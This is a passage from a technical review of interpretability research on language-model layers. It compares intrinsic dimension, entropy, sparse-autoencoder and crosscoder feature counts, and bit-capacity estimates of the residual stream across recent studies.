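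Later studies confirm the peak in other language models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applied TwoNN to the last tokens of 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model, and peaked again in late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 dimensions, or 1 to 3 per cent of model width, in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. Cheng and colleagues found that larger Pythia models had higher peaks, but the increase was not proportional to width.

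### Dips in entropy

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite profile in *Layer by Layer*. They took all the token vectors of a single text, calculated the matrix of their dot products and measured the entropy of its eigenvalues. The exponential of this entropy is an effective rank like the one above, but calculated without first subtracting the average vector. In Pythia-410M, the entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers. It stayed high throughout BERT and was fairly flat in Mamba, which is not a transformer. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger ones had deeper dips.

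Skean and colleagues interpret the dip in entropy as the removal of irrelevant detail, which would make a layer more useful as its entropy falls. In nearly all of 32 tasks that use activations as text embeddings, some intermediate layer, often around the middle of the network, outperformed the final one.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) attributes the dip in entropy mainly to the vector at the beginning-of-text marker, which becomes extremely long in the middle layers of many language models. Across six models, entropy fell at the same depth where this vector became extremely long.

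Suppose a text has 101 token vectors, all orthogonal and of length 1, so their effective rank is 101. If the first vector becomes 100 times longer, it accounts for 99 per cent of the total squared length, and the effective rank drops to 1.1. The other 100 vectors haven't changed, so a probe at any of those positions reads exactly what it did before.

The dip also depends on where in the layer it is measured. Skean and colleagues found only mild compression in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, but a marked drop after these outputs were added to the residual stream. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) finds that, in all six of its models, MLP outputs in the middle layers needed the most principal axes to reconstruct accurately. The middle layers may therefore write varied information into a stream whose total variance comes mostly from a few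 large values.

### Sources of disagreement between profiles

Both the peaks and the dips appear in the Pythia family, so the contrast does not come from comparing different kinds of model. Cheng and colleagues compare one vector from each of many texts, while Skean and colleagues compare the vectors within one text. Only the comparison within a text includes a beginning-of-text marker, which has a very long vector. The dimension across texts can therefore peak at the same depth where the entropy within a text dips.

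Large values in a few coordinates have a similar effect. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) calculates a participation ratio from the energy in each coordinate of the MLP activations. In a 2-billion-parameter model of constant width, this ratio fell below 5 per cent of the width by about layer 10, while a model whose width varies with depth kept about 1,000 effective dimensions in its middle layers. The study attributes such drops to outlier coordinates. A coordinate with the same large value for every input lowers this ratio but doesn't change the distances between activation vectors or a participation ratio based on variance.

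Token position probably explains part of the disagreement between Valeriani and Cheng about where meaning appears. Cheng and colleagues point out that they used the last token and trained probes, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and checked whether neighbouring inputs had the same label. The two teams also studied different kinds of data, and neither varied these choices one at a time.

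The nearest-neighbour estimators mostly agree. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, TwoNN and an estimator that uses more neighbours gave similar results at every layer except layer 0. But local and global measures can differ widely on the same activations. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 for reasoning in every domain and model size it covers, while the global dimension varies greatly.

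Other differences remain unexplained. OPT peaks much later than the other models of its size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts the principal axes needed to explain 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the variance, and finds that the trend in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia is the opposite of that in the middle layers of BERT, Gemma and Llama.

A low effective dimension can also be a sign of failed training. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares several training runs of a 768-wide model, using one vector per vocabulary token at each layer. The successful runs had an average participation ratio of 98 to 107 over the first five layers. In two failed runs, the ratio fell to 2.2 and 1.1 at layer 1. The failed runs scored higher on the study's measure of how predictable representations are, because their representations varied less.

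### Many features in few dimensions

None of these dimensions can be converted into a number of features. Take m independent yes-or-no features that are equally common, with random representation vectors of equal length in d dimensions. The participation ratio can be calculated as the squared trace of the covariance matrix divided by the trace of its square. Since the average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/d, this gives approximately

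PR = md / (m + d)

For d = 4,096, the participation ratio is 2,048 with 4,096 features, about 3,570 with 28,000 and about 4,080 with a million. It can never exceed 4,096, so it barely increases as features are added once they far outnumber the dimensions. Counting features in superposition requires estimates of the individual features, such as sparse autoencoder activations, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses to compute an entropy-based count.

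A low intrinsic dimension does not mean that few values are readable either. Suppose that an angle θ takes every value from 0 to 360 degrees equally often, and that a layer stores

x = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

The intrinsic dimension is 1, because θ determines all four coordinates. But the coordinates have equal variances and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 4, and four linear probes can read four uncorrelated values exactly. Adding coordinates for more multiples of θ can fill all 4,096 dimensions of a layer without raising the intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension peaks of 20 to 30 in language models are therefore not evidence that a layer holds only 20 to 30 linearly readable features.

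### One feature in several dimensions

The opposite error is to count every dimension as a separate feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* searches for features that cannot be split into independent one-dimensional parts. It finds that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calculations like adding a number of days to a weekday.

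Seven equally common days spaced evenly around a circle can be counted as one feature, two dimensions or seven successful probes. The participation ratio is 2, and LEACE would delete two dimensions to erase the day. But a separate linear probe can identify each of the seven days. A probe that points at Monday outputs 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them.

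Researchers still dispute whether such a circle is one continuous feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that the circles represent time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday circle using 49,678 web passages that end in a weekday. It replaces the last word of each passage with each of the seven days and compares the resulting vectors at layer 28. An activation between Monday and Tuesday could represent a time between the two days, or it could represent Monday, shifted by the preceding text. In the second case, the vectors for all seven versions of a passage should shift together, and the space between the days would contain information about the context, not time.

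## Counting the features in a layer with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than the width d, whereas the participation ratio cannot exceed d. The autoencoder learns its directions from unlabelled activations, so researchers do not need a list of named features in advance and work out afterwards what each direction means.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

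Each entry i in the dictionary has a probe vector bᵢ, which reads it from the activations, and a representation vector aᵢ, which writes it back. For an activation vector x, the value of the entry is

zᵢ = max(bᵢ · x + cᵢ, 0)

where cᵢ is a learned constant. With n entries, the autoencoder rebuilds the activation vector as

x̂ = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

Training adjusts the vectors and constants to minimise the average, over many activation vectors, of

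|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so most entries are 0 on any one input. A larger λ gives sparser values and worse reconstructions. TopK autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the k largest values.

An entry in the autoencoder's dictionary is dead if it never activates and live otherwise. The simplest estimate of the number of features in a layer is the number of live entries.

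### Dictionary size

This estimate is flawed because the researcher chooses n before training. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on the same activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one dictionary per model, trained on a middle layer, and reports, for every language model, settings that left no entry dead. With those settings, the number of live entries equals the n that the researcher chose.

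Dead entries are also an imperfect measure of how many features a layer has. In many protein and vision models, most entries stayed dead even with the best settings. These models had coordinates with large, nearly constant values on every token. Such coordinates also appear in the middle layers of some language models, so a drop in live entries at a given depth could reflect a few outlier coordinates rather than a shortage of features.

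### Effective features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues replace the plain count with one that gives rare and weak entries less weight:

1. Run the model on many inputs and add up the values of each entry. Divide by the total for all entries to get the entry's share pᵢ.
2. Calculate the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
3. Take the exponential, F = exp(H), as the number of effective features.
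4. Divide by the width to get the degree of superposition, F/d.

F equals n if all entries have the same share and 1 if a single entry has all the activation. Suppose that a layer with two dimensions has a dictionary of four entries, which activate as follows on 100 inputs:

| Entry | Active inputs | Value when active | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.4 |
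| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 |

The entropy is −2 × 0.4 ln 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = 1.19, so F = exp(1.19) = 3.30 and F/d = 1.65. The first two entries count equally, because a rare but strong entry can have the same total as a common but weak one.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to 99.9 per cent. They calculated reference values from the networks' weights, then trained a 40-entry autoencoder on each network's activations and calculated F/d from the entries. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94, which shows that the measure orders toy networks correctly. But the reference values are estimates of superposition from the weights, so the test does not compare F with the number of features that a probe can read.

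Bereska and colleagues tested how F depends on dictionary size, using a network of 64 hidden neurons that computes parities of short bit strings. With λ of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the number of neurons. With λ = 0.01 it kept rising, and with λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. They conclude that the absolute values of F depend on the autoencoder, but that comparisons under identical settings remain valid.

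### The profile in Pythia-70M

Their only language model is Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a width of 512. They used existing dictionaries of 32,768 entries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer, and measured activations on 20,000 texts.

The count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and dropped at the end. It peaked at the MLP output of layer 1, the second of the six layers. The paper gives two values for this peak, 10,000 effective features (about 20 times the width) and 5,600 (11 times). The second value is almost three quarters lower than the plain count of 21,000 live entries because it is based on entropy. The earlier typical-case estimate for linear readouts, exp(d/8k), allows either number in a layer of this width only if at most about seven features are active at once.

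MLP outputs had the most effective features overall, followed by the residual stream and then attention outputs. The peak therefore describes what one MLP adds, whereas a probe normally reads the whole residual stream. Bereska and colleagues compare the profile to the peaks in intrinsic dimension described above, but the resemblance is loose because F measures only how evenly activation is spread over entries.

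### Effective features and neurons

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. They derive this from Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns messages sent one symbol at a time. If symbol i has probability pᵢ, exp(H) is the number of equally likely symbols that would be just as unpredictable. In a layer, however, several entries are active at once, each with its own value.

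As a result, F can be too low. A linear readout needs four dimensions to keep four independently varying features free of interference, however rare or weak three of them are. But if their shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, F is only 1.18, so two neurons would appear to be more than enough.

F can also be too high. Two features that have equal shares and are never active together give F = 2, but one neuron can store both, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the ReLU decoder fails only when both features are active.

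The best evidence for reading F as a literal count of features comes from small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The reversal model had about 12 effective features (F) in 45 dimensions (d). As Bereska and colleagues compressed it, F/d rose from about 0.3 to 1. When they compressed it further, F fell along with the width, and the model eventually failed. They suggest that models cannot use superposition on these tasks because the features are active on most inputs. The two counterexamples are more relevant to language models, where most features are rare. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F for comparisons, not as a literal count.

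### Entries that persist between layers

Some studies count only certain kinds of entry at each depth. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searched two million entries across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that respond to a single language. Most were in the middle to late layers, as were entries shared by 2 to 8 languages. Entries shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. So the count can rise with depth for one kind of feature while it falls for another.

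The same feature can also appear in the dictionaries of many layers, because features can persist in the residual stream. Researchers find these repeats by pairing each entry at one layer with the most similar entry at another. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that most residual-stream entries change relatively little across layers.

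Paired entries also tend to keep their meaning. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically generated descriptions of paired entries. The descriptions' average similarity was 0.68 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.16 for pairs with weakly similar ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the values were 0.61 and 0.32.

Adding the feature counts of several layers therefore counts many features more than once. If two layers have 10,000 features each and share 8,000 of them, they have 12,000 different features in total, not 20,000.

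### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids pairing by training one dictionary on several layers at once. Each entry has one value for all the layers but a separate probe vector and representation vector for each:

zᵢ = max(Σ_L bᵢ,L · x_L + cᵢ, 0)

x̂_L = Σᵢ zᵢ aᵢ,L

Here x_L is the activation vector at layer L. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) also describes crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones, and others that compare two models.

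The length of aᵢ,L shows how strongly entry i contributes to the reconstruction of layer L. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on eight middle layers of four language models. For each entry, they divided the sum of the eight lengths by the largest, which gives 1 for an entry confined to one layer and 8 for an entry spread evenly across all eight. The average in Pythia-410M was above 7.

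Demou and colleagues then set the input from one layer at a time to zero and measured how much the entry's value changed. Suppose removing one layer changes the value by 80 per cent, another by 40 per cent, and each of the other six by 5 per cent. The sum of the changes divided by the largest change is 1.5/0.8 ≈ 1.9. This ratio averaged about 2 for Pythia-410M. They conclude that most entries depend on only one or two layers, and that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span many.

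The second measure shows where the crosscoder reads a feature, but not how long the feature persists. If all eight layers store a feature equally well, the crosscoder can read it from one of them and still rebuild it in the other seven, so removing any of those seven changes nothing. Finding out where the feature is readable would still require a separate probe at each layer.

Demou and colleagues also trained a modified crosscoder, which links the weights of different layers and hides random layers during training. This roughly doubled the average number of layers on which an entry depended. It also changed how many entries had a recognisable meaning, according to a language model that judged the words on which each entry activated:

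| Model | Standard crosscoder | Modified crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 405 | 3,319 |

Both crosscoders had 16,384 entries and read the same layers of the same models. The training method alone can therefore change the count of meaningful entries by a factor of 3 to 13.

### Splitting and random seeds

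A larger dictionary may split one feature among several entries. Peng and colleagues give the example of text that begins with the letter "a". The table shows how often the relevant entries of two dictionaries activated on text that begins with each of four longer prefixes.

| Dictionary size | Entry | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
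| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

For the same activations, the smaller dictionary has one entry for the letter and the larger one has four. The larger dictionary's "a" entry misses most of the text that the other three cover.

Splitting also raises the number of effective features, F. If an entry with share p splits into r equal parts, the entropy increases by p ln r, so F grows by a factor of r^p. If every entry splits into two equal parts, F doubles without any change in the layer.

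Dictionaries also differ when only the random seed changes, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work. Two dictionaries of the same size can still have similar numbers of live entries, so the count may not change, but it becomes harder to interpret. If two dictionaries of 10,000 entries each share only 6,000, together they contain 14,000 directions, so neither is a complete list.

### The recovery principle

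Peng and colleagues argue that this instability is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They assume that activations are sparse sums of these features and that no two features always occur together, and prove that a dictionary with n entries and a suitable sparsity recovers the most common features. Recovery is guaranteed for any feature whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all features beyond the n most common. If frequency falls off with the square of a feature's rank, the guarantee covers on the order of √n features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger fraction than the guarantee covers.

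The theory predicts that many entries of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70 per cent of the entries in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different text collections shared 26 to 59 per cent of their entries. Principal axes fitted to the same collections shared at most 15 per cent, and usually close to 0. Random directions in the same space would have cosine similarities far below 0.7, so these matches are very unlikely to be due to chance.

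They also found that splitting can reverse. Recovery of the prefix "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active entries per input as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active entries.

This is good evidence that many entries are more than products of one training run. On this theory, larger dictionaries find a larger share of the common features, but the total number of features remains unknown and is probably very large. The experiments also used each model's final embedding of a text, so they do not show how the number changes with depth.

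A feature that remains in a large dictionary can still be a narrower version of another. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 such pairs in the largest dictionary for one model, including "Potatoes" under "Food" and "Hash browns" under "Potatoes". Both features in a pair may be worth listing separately, but they are not independent of each other.

### Features missing from the reconstruction

Counting a dictionary's features misses any that it fails to reconstruct. Demou and colleagues also trained ordinary autoencoders, each on a single layer, and report two measures of how well they reconstructed the activations. The last column shows 1 − c², the smallest possible squared error as a share of the activation vector's squared length, where c is the given cosine similarity.

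| Model | Variance explained | Cosine similarity | Implied error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 93% | 0.962 | 7% |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 0.936 | 12% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 98% | 0.929 | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 0.922 | 15% |

For Pythia-410M, the error is less than 1 per cent by one measure and about 12 per cent by the other. A few very long activation vectors could explain the difference, because they dominate the total variance but count the same as any other vector in an average of cosines. Since such vectors appear at particular depths, changes in explained variance from layer to layer may partly reflect where they occur.

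A sparse autoencoder with only moderate reconstruction error can still miss most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

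Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activations. An autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features, which are the majority.

Unequal frequencies are only part of the problem. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active entries instead of the number on each input, recovered 3 of 3,200, though it still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

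### Dictionaries held close to random directions

The true features of real activations are unknown, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on learning the dictionary's directions. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared ordinary training with two restricted versions. In one, each representation vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the other, the representation vectors were frozen, and training adjusted only the rest of the autoencoder.

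| Score | Ordinary training | Held near random | Fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.88 | |
| Best single entry as a probe | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

The scores come from several settings and types of autoencoder. For the second row, a language model described an entry based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether other texts would activate it. Causal editing tests whether changing a few entries can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

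Counting the entries with accurate descriptions would give almost the same number for dictionaries held near random directions as for ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries' size partly explains the probing result, since some of tens of thousands of entries will match any given concept by chance.

Entries restricted to stay "near random" can still move a long way towards real features. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting direction. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically overlap by only 0.02. Reconstruction and causal editing were clearly worse when the vectors could not move at all, so learned directions matter for some scores. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not as a verdict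 against sparse autoencoders.

### Dictionary entries and supervised probes

An entry's value is a weighted sum of the activations, with negative values set to zero. A supervised probe could use the same weights, so with enough labelled data and the same accuracy measure, the best linear probe for a named feature is at least as accurate as the best single entry of this kind. TopK entries are a partial exception, because whether one is active also depends on the others. A probe may also detect a feature that no single entry detects, because the dictionary may have split the feature across several entries or left it in the reconstruction error.

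Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders at every depth of an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The probes read whether each square was empty, held the player's own piece or held an opponent's piece, and their accuracy increased with depth. The autoencoders' dictionary entries that best predicted the same property mostly concerned corners and edges in layer 1. In layers 2 and 4 they also covered the central squares, where pieces change colour often.

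Du and colleagues also looked for entries that predict whether a piece is stable, meaning that the opponent can no longer flip it. They found most of these in layers 2 to 4 and suggest that later layers use their capacity for other things. But they trained probes only for the state of each square, so a probe for stability might still succeed in layers 5 to 8. The stability entries also varied between the two random seeds they tried, and may have detected simpler patterns instead, such as occupied corners.

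They conclude that dictionaries give a clearer picture of what each layer represents, while probes mainly find whatever helps classification. But helping classification is the criterion for counting a feature as readable. Dictionaries are more useful for suggesting features to probe for. Here, if an entry seems to track stability, a researcher could label stable pieces and fit a probe for them at all eight layers.

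## How many bits a layer carries and how many features later layers can use

Dictionary entries, effective dimensions and successful probes describe what a layer contains, but they do not show whether it is short of space. Elhage and colleagues argue that layers are short of space, and they describe the dimensions of the residual stream as its bandwidth.

### The bandwidth argument

Layers communicate through one shared sum, the residual stream, and whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. This does not by itself cause crowding, because layers can write to separate subspaces. An attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, and a stream of 4,096 dimensions has room for 32 separate subspaces of 128. Elhage and colleagues also found that in wide models, the token embeddings and the vectors that score the next token mostly occupy a small fraction of the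 dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other layers.

Elhage and colleagues infer that the residual stream is crowded because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. This evidence is indirect, because later layers do not need to recover every neuron's output. All the neurons at a position compute their outputs from the same text. Many may be inactive on a given input, and a hundred neurons that respond to closely related properties may need only a few dimensions between them. How many dimensions the stream needs depends on how many separate values later layers use at once.

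*Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) gives more direct evidence that space in the residual stream is scarce. It replaces the activation vector with a matrix, so the residual stream can grow while model size and compute per example stay constant. A larger stream improved both data and compute efficiency. The usual width therefore seems to limit models, although this result does not show how many more features the larger stream contained.

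The weights of some components suggest that they clear space in the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. Such a neuron can read a value of 3 along a direction w and add −3w, which leaves 0. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and appear to write back the negative of part of what they read. Elhage and colleagues note that the deletion may happen only in some cases. For example, a ReLU neuron could cancel a value of 3 but would leave −3 in place.

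Elhage and colleagues also say that the residual stream has a deeply linear structure. Hewitt disagrees in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The activation vector is a sum of the layers' contributions, but each contribution depends non-linearly on the earlier ones. If a researcher adds a vector v after layer 10, layers 11 to 20 all receive different inputs and write different outputs, so the activation vector after layer 20 changes by v plus the changes in those outputs. The MLPs and normalisation steps make the total change hard to predict. The final activation vector of a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others. Hewitt therefore argues that the additive form doesn't guarantee that methods such as steering will work, and that they have to be tested in experiments.

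The bandwidth argument still holds despite this objection because it relies only on addition. But normalisation makes signal strength a limited resource, as dimensions already are. Suppose an activation vector has length 10 and a component of 1 along some feature's direction. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces that component to 0.1. If later layers add vectors unrelated to the feature until the sum has length 40, the component is still 1 before rescaling, but the next block receives only 0.025.

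### The precision limit

Width alone does not limit the number of bits, since the digits of a single exact real number could encode any text. A limit requires an assumption about precision. Suppose that each coordinate lies between −R and R, and that two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable. An interval of length 2R has room for at most 1 + 2R/δ such values, so d coordinates have at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ distinguishable combinations. As Shi and colleagues state the bound, the number of bits is at most

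d log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

The table shows the limit for d = 4,096.

| Smallest difference δ | Values per coordinate | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2R (only the sign counts) | 2 | 4,096 |
| R | 3 | 6,492 |
| R/10 | 21 | 17,991 |
| R/100 | 201 | 31,339 |
| R/1,000 | 2,001 | 44,919 |

A layer with 4,096 coordinates stored as 16-bit numbers can carry at most 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 bits. Making the resolution ten times finer adds only about 3.3 bits per coordinate, so the limit doesn't depend much on the choice of δ.

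The text sets a much lower limit, and this one changes with depth. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the embedding at one position can take 128,256 values, so it contains at most 17 bits. Once attention has brought in information from earlier positions, the activation vector can contain up to 17 bits for every token so far, so a text of 20 tokens has at most 340 bits. Reaching 65,536 bits would take about 3,860 tokens chosen at random.

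### Active features in bits

If exactly k of m yes-or-no features are active and every combination is equally likely, identifying the combination takes log₂ (m choose k) bits. When k is small compared with m, this is approximately

k log₂ m − log₂ k!

The subtraction is needed because the order of the active features carries no information. If some combinations are more likely than others, the number of bits is lower.

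This formula converts the earlier estimates for linear readouts into bits. For typical combinations, the estimate was m = exp(d/8k), which makes the first term

k log₂ m = d / (8 ln 2) ≈ 0.18d

For d = 4,096, the first term is 739 bits for any k. With 50 of 28,000 features active, the second term is 214 bits. Subtracting it leaves 524 bits, which is 0.8 per cent of the 65,536 bits available at 16-bit precision and 13 per cent of the 4,096 bits that the signs of the coordinates could hold.

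If the readout must work for every combination of active features, the first term falls to about 0.09d/k, because the required width grows roughly as k². With 5 of 28,000 features active, the total is 67 bits. A decoder that uses sparsity needs a width of order k log(m/k), so the number of bits it can recover grows in proportion to the width even in the worst case.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, calculate a similar limit for a network that stores a sequence of symbols. Each symbol has its own random vector. At every step, the network transforms its current state, typically by a rotation, and adds the next symbol's vector. To retrieve a symbol, a decoder reverses the transformations made since that symbol was added, takes the dot product of the result with each symbol's vector, and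 chooses the symbol with the largest dot product.

Suppose a network of 10,000 neurons stores 625 symbols, each drawn from a set of 27 (the letters and a space). The interference in each reading then has a standard deviation of √(625/10,000) = 0.25. The correct symbol's reading averages 1, which is four standard deviations above the average for the other symbols. An approximation by Frady and colleagues gives an accuracy of 94 per cent. Each symbol carries log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits, so the network holds just under 0.3 bits per neuron, before allowing for errors.

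Such networks reach at most about 0.5 bits per neuron. Several ways of choosing the random vectors gave the same capacity, and a recurrent network that learned its own representation did no better. The 0.5 figure is higher than the 0.18 bits above because the decoder picks the strongest candidate and may make some mistakes, whereas the earlier estimate requires all m readings to be on the correct side of a fixed threshold.

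### Text in a single vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a language model can recover from one vector. They placed a separate trainable vector in front of each text, kept all the model's weights fixed, and used gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model predicted the text from it. They counted a length as recoverable if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly, given the correct preceding tokens.

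They also measured information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's total log loss on the text. The table compares passages from books with lists of random words.

| Model | Longest book text, tokens | Gain on books, bits | Longest random text, tokens | Gain on random text, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 396 | 65 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |
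| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 3,292 | 460 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

Llama-3.1-8B recovered half as many tokens of random text as of book text, but the gain in bits was nearly the same. The limit therefore depends on how unpredictable a text is rather than on its length. The models did about as well on fan fiction published after October 2024, so memorised books do not explain the results.

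For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain is 1.2 bits per dimension, or 7 per cent of the 16-bit limit. The number of tokens recovered depends heavily on the decoder. Models with about 1 billion parameters recovered 128 to 512, and the larger Pythia-2.8B recovered only 128.

Gradient descent can set an optimised input vector to any value, including values that no text produces in an ordinary activation. The vector only has to make the model output one text, whereas an ordinary activation also has to support the model's prediction for the current position. The whole model decodes the vector, running every layer again for each token, which takes far more computation than a linear probe's weighted sum.

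The experiment therefore shows that vectors with this much recoverable text exist, but not that layers produce them. Networks that compute a compressed vector from a text in the ordinary way do much worse, typically compressing at most about 10 tokens per vector without loss, according to Kuratov and colleagues.

| Estimate for d = 4,096 | Bits | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit coordinates | 65,536 | 16 |
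| Optimised input vector, Llama-3.1-8B, books | 4,866 | 1.2 |
| Signs of the coordinates | 4,096 | 1 |
| Superposed symbols, Frady and colleagues | 2,048 | 0.5 |
| Linear readout, typical 50 of 28,000 features | 524 | 0.13 |
| Linear readout, any 5 of 28,000 features | 67 | 0.016 |

### Storing features and computing new ones

These estimates cover only storage, but later layers also have to compute new features from the stored ones. For example, "asks a question in French" is true when both "asks a question" and "is in French" are true. Shi and colleagues review how much width this computation needs.

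Adler and Shavit (2024) compare storage and computation for combinations of this kind, called ANDs. If the number of active features is fixed, a layer can store exponentially many features in d dimensions. Computing new ones is harder because the weights have to specify which outputs to compute:

1. Choose n pairs of input features. A network can output their ANDs in n! different orders, and each order is a different function.
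2. A network design with B bits of weights can implement at most 2ᴮ functions. To cover every order, B must be at least log₂ n!, which is roughly n log₂ n.
3. A fixed number of layers of width d has on the order of d² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, n can be at most of order d²/log d.

An MLP with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons has 134 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. By this argument, it can produce every ordering of at most about 86 million outputs. The storage formulas allow far more features than that when few are active.

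Adler and Shavit's full proof also covers networks that err on a fixed share, below one half, of a specified set of inputs. They construct a network that comes close to the limit when at most two features are active. It needs on the order of √n log n neurons, and many such networks can run one after another without errors building up.

Their limit applies to a design that must be able to produce every ordering, and a single function may need much less. Hänni and colleagues (2024) study one fixed function, which computes the ANDs of all pairs of m features. Each neuron in their construction connects to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. A probe reads the AND of one pair by averaging the neurons connected to both features. If the inputs are also in superposition, a width of √m is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

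If every input feature has its own coordinate, a width of order log⁸ m is enough for m features. This width grows very slowly with m, but it is about 25 billion for a million features, so the result has little bearing on layers of realistic size. The result also does not show that training would find these weights.

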